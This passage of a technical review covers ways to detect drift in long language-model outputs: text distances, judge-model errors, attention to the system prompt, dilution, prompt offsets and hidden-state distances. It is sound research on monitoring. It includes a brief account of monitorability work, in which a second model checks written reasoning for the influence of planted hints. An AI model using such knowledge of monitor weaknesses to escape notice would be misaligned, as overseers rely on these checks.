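The reported correlation with human ratings is above 0.82. But the score can never fall, so it does not reflect recoveries, and agents repair many of their errors. It can also rise simply because a conversation is longer, so a fair test has to compare conversations at the same turn.

All distance measures have trouble telling drift from a change of topic that the user requested. If a user asks for a guide to opening a bakery that begins with recipes and ends with tax returns, the embeddings of the first and last pages will be far apart even though the model has followed the request. If the model never moved on from recipes, the distance would be smaller but the guide would be worse.

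Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, measured how much a model's wording can change without a matching change in behavior. They edited the statements of 50 programming problems and compared the models' explanations before and after. Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one moved the median explanation by about 0.24. Of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more, over half came with code that still passed the original tests. The study used edited prompts rather than long runs, but the same could happen whenever a model rephrases itself. Word-overlap measures are even more sensitive to phrasing because they count every harmless paraphrase as a difference (*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, 2026).

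An abrupt change of topic does not necessarily make answers less accurate either. When unrelated topics interrupted the conversations in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), the score for correct facts rose from 17.7% to 20.5%, while the score for hallucinations rose from 3.8% to 4.8%.

The start of the conversation is sometimes the wrong reference. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents whose users replace or withdraw parts of their request partway through, so an agent that stayed close to the first request would be failing. One alternative is to compare each passage with the one just before it. *TrajWiki* (2026) tracks an agent's memory records as they accumulate updates. Longer records are less similar to their first version, but neighboring versions stay about as similar to each other as before. However, comparing neighbors would miss a bad drift made up of many small steps.

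An alarm threshold can be too low even when the reference is sensible. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compares the average embedding of 500 approved reasoning texts with the average of an agent's latest 100. If the operator sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the approved set, an agent that hasn't drifted exceeds a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms about 90% of the time. The agent's average covers only 100 texts, so it is noisier than the 250-text averages used to set the threshold and lies further from the reference even when nothing has changed.

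### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Models that talk to each other for a long time may converge on recurring themes. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a 2025 report by Anthropic that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of cases. They looked for such end states, which they call attractors, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In each debate, one model supported a statement and the other, either a copy of the same model or a different one, opposed it.

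Their method removes much of the topic problem. They embed every reply as a vector e of 384 numbers and subtract the average of all replies on the same topic:

x = e − (average of e over all replies on that topic)

This works because many debates cover each topic. An operator watching a single run has no such average to subtract.

Copies of each model debated each other for 20 turns. The replies of different models started in a shared region and moved apart as the debates went on. When the team repeated selected debates with new random seeds, they ended in similar places. The models also moved apart when the team assigned no sides.

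Ko and Geiping also report a separation score for each of eight models. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final replies from their center. The scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and they take values above 1 as evidence of separate regions. But the score can't be below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that, so the repeated debates are stronger evidence than this score.

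When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies from their debates with copies of themselves. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness may arise because the two models were answering each other in the same conversation, while the comparison replies came from separate conversations. Style also spread between models, and those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself. This change is recognizable, but a debate that shows it can still contain sound arguments.

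### Errors made by judge models

Ko and Geiping used a judge model to score such traits, and judge models make mistakes of their own. Luo and Laban had both a judge, Qwen-max, and human annotators look for echoing. These are the rates for conversations between two copies of the same model:

| Model | Ordinary labels: judge | Ordinary labels: humans | New labels: judge | New labels: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
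| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 82% | 7.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 41% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16% | 19% | 7.2% | 0% |

Going by the judge alone, the new labels helped DeepSeek only modestly, whereas the human annotators saw the problem disappear.

The judge's accuracy varies a lot with the task. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with people about whether the tone of a conversation had changed, with a kappa of 0.888. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), the judge found only 15 of the 30 turns that human annotators had labeled as drift, though it raised no false alarms. If a researcher used that judge's labels to test an internal monitor, any correct alarm on the 15 missed turns would count as false.

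### Coherent text with wrong answers

Some failures are hard to detect from the text. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B kept track of quantities such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns, with software computing the exact answer at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher.

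Şenol measured coherence by checking whether consecutive steps in a reply contradict each other. Coherence fell much less than accuracy, because a model can start from a wrong stock figure and reason consistently from there. Repeated replies to the same question became more similar, though only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for this measure.

A measure counted as an early warning only if it raised an alarm before the drop in accuracy triggered one, stayed within a set false-alarm rate, and did both across models. None of the measures met all three conditions, partly because there was too little data. Even with 100 turns of one conversation, the detectors could find only very large drops.

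## Attention to the prompt: how it is measured, why it falls and what it shows

Measures based on text can detect drift only after the model has written it. Attention weights are computed before each token is chosen, so they could reveal drift earlier. One hypothesis is that a model strays from its instructions when it attends to them less. Attention to the prompt does fall during long runs, but it also falls in runs that go well, because attention is spread over more tokens as the text grows (dilution). A low weight also does not always mean that the prompt has stopped affecting the output.

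### Defining prompt attention

For one layer with H heads, prompt attention at step t is

A(t) = (1/H) × Σ over heads h and prompt tokens j of α_h(t, j)

where α_h(t, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j. If a layer has two heads, and one puts 30% of its weight on the prompt while the other puts 10%, prompt attention is 0.2.

Measured attention depends heavily on the layer. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tests 20 "virtual tokens", learned vectors that take the place of written words in the context. They received 25.2% of the attention in layer 7 and 2.1% in the last layer. Blocking access to them reduced the model's accuracy to its level without them. Someone who looked only at the last layer, as Marwah and colleagues do for the Fatigue Index, might have concluded that the model hardly used them.

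*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 models, which mix layers that attend to the whole context with layers that attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Once the prompt is further back than that, its share of attention in the short-range layers is exactly zero. This lowers the average over all layers, however well the run is going.

The result also depends on which prompt tokens the researcher counts. Another experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* used an automatically optimized instruction of about 1,850 tokens as the prompt. The layers examined gave most of their attention to its opening task statement and its closing rule about format, and little to the criteria in between. Total attention to the instruction could therefore stay steady while attention to one rule disappears. *HIPO* (2026) measures attention to the system prompt (the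 operator's standing instructions) and to the user's message separately, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

Attention sinks are a further complication, because the first token of the context usually belongs to the prompt, and its large weight can hide a decline in attention to the other prompt tokens. If the first token always takes 60% of the weight and all other tokens share the remaining 40% equally, attention to a 64-token prompt falls from 80% at step 64 to 61% at step 1,984. Without the first token, it falls from 20% to 1.2%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) excludes the first token for this reason, along with the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat.

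### Dilution

Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over everything it can see. With a prompt of P tokens and t generated tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/(P + t), so the prompt's share is

P / (P + t)

Real heads have preferences. If a head gives each prompt token w times the weight of a generated token, the share becomes wP / (wP + t). For a prompt of 64 tokens:

| Step t | Equal weights | Prompt tokens weighted 7.4 times as much |
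|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 88% |
| 448 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 1,984 | 3% | 19% |

A factor of 7.4 corresponds to a difference of 2 in the scores before the softmax. A stronger preference delays the fall but cannot prevent it, because a standard transformer's attention scores have an upper limit. Once t is much larger than wP, doubling the length of the text roughly halves the prompt's share.

A fixed alarm threshold would therefore respond mostly to the lengths of the prompt and the generated text. Under equal weights, an alarm set at 10% goes off at step 576 for a 64-token prompt and at step 9,000 for a 1,000-token prompt, whatever the model is writing. Dividing the measured share by P/(P + t) removes this effect for a head with equal weights. For real heads, it is safer to compare the run with healthy runs at the same step and prompt length.

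Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Attention followed 1/t on average, but it swung about 30% above and below that trend from one doubling of the length to the next. Xiang attributes the swings to the way the model encodes positions. A monitor could easily misclassify such a swing as a loss or recovery of focus.

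A model may also give tokens lower attention scores simply because they are further back. Lei and colleagues tried to separate this effect from dilution by using the attention scores before the softmax, which do not shrink just because the context grows. They had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it solve 60 competition math problems and located the key intermediate conclusions in each solution. They then inserted blank filler between these conclusions and the final answer, which increased the distance by up to 40%. In the last layer that could attend to the whole context, the average score from the answer to the conclusions fell by 19.2% for Qwen and 3.3% for Gemma.

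Those percentages are hard to interpret. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so if every score falls by the same amount, no weight changes. A 19.2% drop in a score could mean a large loss of attention or none, depending on how the other tokens' scores changed. The experiment also concerns conclusions that the model wrote itself rather than the prompt, though a prompt at a similar distance might be affected in the same way.

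As a remedy, Lei and colleagues have the model restate its main conclusions from time to time, so that they are closer to the text it is writing. With three restatements, accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and test, by 1.65 percentage points on average. The gain may come from restored attention, but it is weak evidence for that because restating a conclusion also gives the model a chance to correct it.

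### Attention over a conversation

The idea that falling attention makes models abandon their instructions owes much to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One might be told to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the copy told to answer in French at a given round, they replaced its partner's message from that round with a fixed question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had it answer again. A short program then scored how French the answer was.

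The full set has 100 system prompts, each with its own question and scoring program. Across 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, adherence to the system prompt fell substantially within the eight rounds. The model also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had not been given, presumably by picking them up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues then tracked attention to the system prompt in 12 conversations, using the smaller LLaMA2-7B and one attention head, the 11th in layer 24. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If the head weighted all tokens equally, the share would instead fall during each reply. For example, a 100-token system prompt followed by 400 tokens of conversation would get 20% of the attention, and 12.5% after the model wrote a 300-token reply.

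One proposed explanation for the pattern is geometric. In a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers, the vectors of tokens that the model generates stay within a narrow region around those of the prompt. A user's message adds vectors from outside that region. This argument is about where the vectors lie and does not include a calculation of the share of attention given to the prompt.

If the explanation is right, attention to the prompt should stay roughly level throughout a single uninterrupted run, however long. Xiang's 1/t curve doesn't settle this, because people wrote the text after the prompt, so it resembled a user's message more than a model's reply. But Li and colleagues' plateau comes from one of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA2-7B, whose context holds only 4,096 tokens. That is too little evidence to conclude that dilution stops whenever a model processes its own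 text.

They also tested whether raising attention would help. Their method, split-softmax, takes the system prompt's share π in each head and raises it to a power k between 0 and 1:

new share = π^k

If π is 4% and k is 0.5, the new share is 20%. The weights on the system prompt's tokens grow fivefold, and all other weights shrink by a sixth so the total stays at one. Stronger settings made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the two methods lowered MMLU accuracy by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in a conversation, and repeating the system prompt worked better later on.

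Extra attention to the prompt can therefore improve adherence, at least in this model, but this doesn't show that the natural fall in attention caused the drift. Emphasizing an instruction might help even if the drift had another cause, such as a tendency to imitate the other speaker, which these conversations also showed.

### Attention while writing a long document

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied single, uninterrupted outputs by asking models for long documents with a fixed number of sections. The models failed about half of the tasks with up to 50 sections and all of the longer ones, typically by stopping early or skipping from an early section to the last. On a 100-section story, Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 445 words and about ten sections.

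To look for a cause, the researchers traced attention during a diary task with 40 required sections. They averaged the attention weights over all heads, all layers and all prompt tokens that stated a requirement. In both models they show, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, attention peaked at the start of each new section, as expected if the model uses the requirements to determine what comes next.

In the 7B model's run, the peaks were regular until about token 750, when a much larger one appeared and the model then skipped ahead to the final section, which He and colleagues call "attention instability". In the 3B model's run, the peaks continued for about 1,500 tokens before attention fell to nearly zero and the text became repetitive. They call this "attention collapse" and link it to runs that stop early or abandon the task.

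A monitor that raises an alarm when attention to the prompt gets low would catch only the 3B model's failure, because the other failure followed unusually high attention. An alarm for any unusual value would catch both, but setting it requires knowing how much attention varies in healthy runs of the same task.

Near-zero attention to the prompt during repetition may be a consequence of the failure. If attention peaks whenever the model starts a section, the peaks will disappear when it no longer starts new ones, whatever the reason. He and colleagues say that the abnormal patterns come before the failures, but they describe their evidence as correlational and mention other possible causes, such as the training data.

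The proposed remedy doesn't test whether attention explains why the model stops early, because it doesn't change attention. It raises the probability of the next section's title when a section reaches its target length, and it blocks the end token until the last section. With these changes, outputs on the 100-section task averaged 15,651 words. The model could therefore continue for much longer when forced to, but so could a model that stops early for some other reason.

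### Attention and influence

The prompt's influence is hard to infer from attention weights, for two reasons. A head multiplies each weight by a "value" vector computed from the token, so a large weight on a token contributes little if the value vector is small or uninformative. The prompt can also affect the output through the tokens between it and the current one, even if the head gives the prompt no weight.

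Xiong and colleagues encountered the problem while training two reasoning models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. They planted hints in the prompts and measured how well a second model could tell from the written reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. Versions that did well on this test generally gave more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. When answering, they also gave less attention to their reasoning.

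The test works by changing the prompt, so a model that is simply more sensitive to its prompt could score better even if attention to the prompt has not made its reasoning more honest. Xiong and colleagues raise this possibility and add that a shift in attention does not prove that the model uses the information.

Blocking attention is a more direct test than measuring attention weights. If the output stays the same when part of the context is hidden, the model did not need that part at that step, however much weight it had. But hiding the prompt at step 1,000 does not remove what it has already contributed to the first 999 tokens. Measuring the prompt's total remaining effect on the internal state requires changing the prompt itself and keeping the later text fixed.

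### The prompt offset

Xiang does this with teacher forcing. Take two prompts that differ in one word, such as a sentence about rain in Paris and the same sentence about snow. Follow both with the same passage from Wikipedia and record the hidden states along it. Xiang calls the difference between the two runs' states at the same position the prompt offset:

offset(t) = hidden state at t after prompt 2 − hidden state at t after prompt 1

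Xiang averages the hidden states over windows of 16 tokens to reduce noise. The main experiment also averages the offset over eight Wikipedia passages per pair of prompts, which keeps the part of the difference that appears whatever text follows.

The size of the offset declines approximately as a power of the distance from the prompt:

offset size ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means a faster decline. From t = 16 to t = 1,024, the distance grows 64-fold, so the share of the offset that remains is 64^(−α):

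| α | Where it occurs | Offset remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Last layer measured, untrained Pythia-160m | 22% |
| 0.6 | Typical of trained models beyond the first layers | 8% |
| 1 | Dilution under equal weights, once the text is much longer than the prompt | 1.6% |

The models were Pythia (160 million to 1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. It was lower in untrained networks of the same design, about 0.2 to 0.5, so the prompt's effect lasted longer in them.

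The hidden states also vary with the passage, and in the trained models this variation stayed about the same size throughout. As the offset shrinks, it becomes harder to distinguish from that variation. Eventually, it could become impossible to tell from the state which prompt the model had received, even though the whole prompt is still in its context.

A larger change to the prompt produces a larger offset, but the offset shrinks at about the same rate. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. Differences between paraphrases lasted somewhat longer, with an α of 0.59.

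Some of the decline comes from averaging across passages. In trained models, the direction of the offset increasingly depends on the passage, so offsets from different passages partly cancel out. Without this cancellation, α in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m was 0.52 to 0.57, rather than 0.58 to 0.67. The prompt therefore keeps slightly more influence than the main figures indicate, though the form of that influence differs from text to text.

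A more serious limitation is that the Wikipedia passages have nothing to do with the prompts. A remark about Parisian weather is little help in predicting an article on another subject, whereas a request for 40 diary entries matters at every new heading. Xiang did a preliminary test with passages the model had generated from one of the prompts, and α changed by less than 0.1. But averages over 16 tokens could hide brief moments when the prompt matters a lot, such as the peaks He and colleagues saw.

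When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, the offset declined more slowly in the deeper layers of trained models. In the last measured layer of Pythia-1b, α for a one-word change fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Coherent text may give the model more useful recent material to attend to, which would leave less attention for the prompt, but Xiang did not test this explanation.

The power law may not hold for much longer runs. The Pythia measurements stop at about 1,000 to 1,900 tokens and the Qwen ones at 2,048. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decline had already slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, where α was only 0.23 to 0.57, depending on the layer. Xiang traced the slowdown in the first layer to the positional swings in attention, but the cause is less clear for the deeper layers.

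### The effect on the next token

A difference in hidden states matters to a reader only if it changes what the model writes. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured this in the output in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 animal topics with a request beginning "Please write a poem". They then put each poem after a different prompt and recorded how the probabilities of its tokens changed.

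A reworded request changed the probability of a token by 0.010 on average. A prompt that presented the poem as finished and asked for a rating changed it by 0.034. On the fitted curve, the effect of the rating prompt roughly halved, from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. A power law with an α of 0.6 would reduce it to a quarter over the same range, so the effect on the output seems to fade more slowly than Xiang's offset. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and measures all differ.

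The level at which the decline stops is also unclear. Marklová and colleagues estimate that the gap would level off at 0.0016, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.0165. In two of the other four models they tested, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger gap did not fall to the level of the smaller one. A hundred tokens are too few to show whether the role the prompt assigns has a permanent effect in those models.

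### Direct and relay paths

Xiang also examined how information from the prompt reaches a late token. The token can attend to the prompt itself (the direct path) or to a token in between that has already absorbed information from the prompt (the relay path). For example, suppose the 30th token of the Wikipedia passage attends to "snow" in the prompt. The word at that position is the same after either prompt, but its hidden state now carries some information about the snow. The 900th token can get that information by attending to the 30th, without attending to the prompt.

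Relay begins in the second layer. It cannot occur in the first, because the tokens of the shared passage enter that layer with identical vectors. Each attention update is a sum over tokens, so Xiang could split it exactly into a part from the prompt and a part from the passage.

From layer 2 onward in untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 73% to 97% of the squared offset at the end of the passage. Relay hardly declined with distance in the deeper layers, which explains why the prompt's effect lasts so long in untrained networks. Training weakened relay early, between steps 128 and 512, or after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. At the end of training, its share was 41% to 56%.

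These last shares should be read with caution. In the deeper layers of the trained model, α was about 0.4 for the direct part and 0.2 for the relay part, but about 0.6 for their sum. A sum can decline faster than either part only if the parts partly cancel, and at late positions the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions. According to Xiang, only the sum is reliable at this stage.

Attention sinks formed after the early change in how fast the offset declines, so they cannot have caused it, at least in this model. Up to training step 1,000, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer measured. By the end of training, it received 5% to 10% in layers 5 to 11.

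Xiang found that the decline in attention to the prompt predicted the decline of the offset only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, the attention weights missed the large contribution of relay. After that, they were misleading because the first token and punctuation marks within the prompt collected much of the weight but carried no information specific to that prompt. A monitor would run on a fully trained model, where the weights are least informative. In Marwah and colleagues' tests, prompt attention alone did worse than chance at identifying repetitive runs.

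### Boosting attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the offset to decline, cancelling it should stop the decline. Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores between each new token and the prompt's tokens:

bonus = s × ln(n / P)

Here n is the number of tokens in the context, P is the length of the prompt, and s sets the strength of the bonus. At s = 1, the bonus multiplies the weight of each prompt token by n/P before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. For a 64-token prompt in a context of 2,048 tokens, that factor is 32. If all tokens had equal weights before the bonus, the prompt's share would rise from 3% to 51%, and it would stay near one half as the text grew.

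A boost this strong might flatten the curve just by disrupting the network. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the Wikipedia passage. The results below are for layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m:

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Change in perplexity | α, placebo | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
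| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The prompt boost slowed the decline far more than the placebo did. The placebo also had some effect, probably because the first tokens of the passage had absorbed information from the prompt and passed it on. Perplexity rose in both conditions. This is unsurprising in the prompt condition, since attending to an unrelated sentence does not help predict a Wikipedia article.

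Xiang also adjusted the boost separately for each head, trying to keep its attention to a typical prompt token constant. The offset then stopped declining and grew slightly in most layers, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, so the network was no longer working normally. The adjustment also did not hold attention fully constant. The offset grew anyway, which is another sign that the attention weights and the information do not always change together.

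Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decline. This may be too strong, because the bonus grows with distance and would raise the offset at late positions even if something other than dilution had lowered it. The experiment shows that attention to the prompt can preserve the prompt's effect, and that attention to other tokens is much less effective. Untrained networks provide stronger evidence that dilution can produce the decline by itself, since their attention is almost uniform and the prompt's effect still fades.

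Boosting attention to the prompt can also improve behavior. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% at s = 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant bonus of the same average size worked just as well for that model, so the extra attention seems to matter more than whether it exactly offsets dilution.

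As a side effect, the boost made the 1.5-billion-parameter version write about its instruction more often. The share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The experiment forced every output to the full length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, so it might be less common in ordinary use. In eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, the boost did not increase such discussion in the later turns. The improvement was also smaller in these conversations. At the stronger setting, 91% stayed in French throughout, compared with 78% without a boost. With 32 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

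### What the theorem says

Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually shrink towards zero. The theorem covers standard transformers in which every token can attend to the whole context, provided that the vectors entering the normalization steps never get too close to zero. In a network with L layers, the offset at distance t is at most

C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the network but not on the prompt or the text. The 1/t comes from dilution. The logarithm comes from relay, which can pass information on once more in each layer after the first. Logarithms grow so slowly that the 1/t wins in the end. If two models have the same weights and the same generated text behind them but started from different prompts, their predictions for the next token will therefore eventually become almost identical.

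Xiang remarks that the theorem's bound is uninformative at the lengths measured in trained networks. It becomes informative only when the text is much longer than the prompt multiplied by e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, Δ is typically 17 to 18, so e^Δ is more than ten million. In deeper layers it is even larger. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore observations about small models, and the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts them.

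The theorem also leaves open whether small effects add up. It bounds the prompt's influence on each token separately, but the sum of these bounds grows without limit as the text gets longer.

### What survives in the generated text

The theorem and the offset both compare runs with identical text. In free generation, the prompt also affects later output through the text it has already shaped. Xiang tested how much of the prompt can be recovered from that text alone. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m each continued pairs of prompts freely, 32 times per prompt. A simple classifier used the word counts in a short stretch of output to predict which of the two prompts had produced it.

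At step 512, it could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia (guessing would give 50%). It could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre. The test used only three scenes and short stretches of text, 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia. Word counts over so few tokens might miss a difference in genre that a reader would notice.

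The text usually stays in the prompt's language, even though the trace of that language in the hidden state fades about as fast as that of a single changed word. A French prompt makes the first words French, and those words make the next ones likely to be French, so the text soon stays in French with little help from the prompt. In Qwen, however, between 4 and 11 of the 32 continuations per scene changed language, mostly to Chinese.

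Low attention to the prompt may therefore be harmless for an instruction that the model can infer from the text it has already written, such as which language to use. It is probably more worrying for an instruction that the earlier text doesn't reflect, such as a request to end a long report with a reference number given only in the prompt. The model has to get that number from the prompt or from hidden states that encode it, and average attention to the prompt over the preceding 3,000 tokens is weak evidence of whether it will.

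## Drift in the model's hidden states

A hidden state carries what the model has taken from the context so far, whether directly from the prompt or through later tokens. Researchers can therefore measure how far the state has moved since the end of the prompt, without measuring attention. But the state also changes with every ordinary word, so a large movement does not necessarily mean that something is wrong with the generation.

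### Distance from the end of the prompt

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance

D_t = ‖h_t − h_0‖

where h_t is the hidden state at step t, h_0 is the state at the last token of the prompt, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Marwah and colleagues use the top layer and treat persistent growth in D_t as a sign that the model's internal representation is moving away from the task. D_t is not the same as Xiang's prompt offset, which compares two runs with different prompts at the same position and usually shrinks over a long text.

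When both states have the same length r, the distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

D = r × √(2(1 − cos θ))

Cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 give distances of 0.45r, r and 1.41r. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so unrelated states would typically be about 1.41r apart if states pointed in all directions equally. Once D_t reaches that distance, it stops rising. Like the text-based distances, it may therefore fail to distinguish a topic change the user asked for from a collapse into gibberish.

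The hidden state may move far from h_0, the state at the last prompt token, within only a few tokens. The top-layer state determines the prediction for the next token, so it can change sharply between the middle of a name and the end of a sentence. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from h_0. It is therefore unclear whether distance from h_0 measures how far the model has drifted from the task.

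Real hidden states are also not spread evenly over all directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that the average cosine between random pairs of states exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in all five families of open models studied, and reached 0.99 in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. At cosines of 0.85 and 0.99, two unrelated states of length r are only 0.55r and 0.14r apart. In four of the families, the average dropped sharply in the last two layers. D_t therefore has more room to rise in those layers, and an alarm threshold chosen for one layer may be useless in another.

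### Euclidean and cosine distance

Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, ignores the lengths of the vectors. If a state doubles in length but keeps its direction, the Euclidean distance between the old and new states equals the original length, while the cosine distance is 0. Because the model rescales the top hidden state before computing the logits, a change in length alone has little effect on the next token. This is a reason to prefer cosine distance in the top layer. Marwah and colleagues list cosine distance among the alternatives worth studying.

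A few entries with very large values can dominate the cosine between two hidden states. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that found single entries in the thousands in large language models. Suppose two vectors both have 30 in the same position, and their other 100 entries are all 1 or −1 in unrelated patterns. Their cosine is about 0.9, even though those 100 entries match no more often than by chance. Standardizing each entry so that all of them vary on the same scale reduces this problem.

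Euclidean distance is unaffected by the large entry as long as it stays the same, but is too sensitive to changes in it. In this example the two vectors are 14.1 apart. Raising only the large entry in one vector, from 30 to 45, would move that vector by 15, more than all the other differences combined.

### One reference token or an average

Comparing averages of hidden states over many tokens reduces the influence of individual words. Suppose each state is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one that stays the same throughout a topic and one that depends on the current word. If the word parts are unrelated to each other, two single states from the same topic have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two averages over 64 tokens each have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because the word parts mostly cancel out. But an average over 64 tokens changes more slowly after a sudden failure.

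He and colleagues used such averages to track Qwen2.5-7B over 10,000 tokens of a document with many sections. They averaged the states over 64 tokens and all layers, and took the window at step 100 as the reference. They compared ordinary decoding with guided decoding, their method of boosting the next section's title:

| Step | Cosine with step 100, ordinary decoding | Cosine with step 100, guided decoding |
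|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

In text from ordinary decoding, about 69% of three-token sequences were repeated on average, compared with 4% under guided decoding. Low similarity therefore coincided with failure in this experiment. But the model usually stopped after a few hundred words on the 100-section task, so runs that lasted 10,000 tokens under ordinary decoding were probably unusual. The regular section titles may also have kept the guided runs similar to their beginnings.

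By step 4,000, the guided runs had still lost about a third of their similarity to their beginnings, which He and colleagues attribute to the changing topic. An alarm set at 0.75 would have gone off in those runs too. At step 1,000, the ordinary runs were slightly more similar to their beginnings than the guided ones were, so the measure gave no early warning.

The choice of reference also matters because the model has already written part of its answer by step 100. The comparison therefore shows whether the model is still doing what it did at the start. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for 40 diary entries and the model wrote a fantasy story from the first line. Such a run could stay close to its reference while ignoring the request entirely.

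### Drift as the context grows

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to link drift to hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. They tested six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In each of 15 rounds, they added another snippet of text to the question. One version used relevant, mostly accurate snippets with some errors, and the other used irrelevant ones. Because the researchers supplied the added text, the experiment does not show how a model drifts over its own output.

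After each round they compared the model's internal state with its state for the question alone:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Cosine drift | Direction of the last token's hidden state in the final layer |
| Entropy drift | How widely attention is spread |
| Jensen–Shannon drift | How much two attention distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 0.693 (no overlap) |
| Spearman drift | Whether the attention weights have the same ranking |

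Wei and colleagues report that all four measures rose and then leveled off after about five to seven rounds. Their own figures for cosine drift do not fit this description well. With relevant snippets:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.228 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.307 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.271 | 0.329 | 0.339 |

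Most of the movement occurred by the third round, and in Falcon3-7B the state moved slightly back towards its starting point. Entropy drift, by contrast, did not level off. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1.57 in round 5 to 2.03 in round 15.

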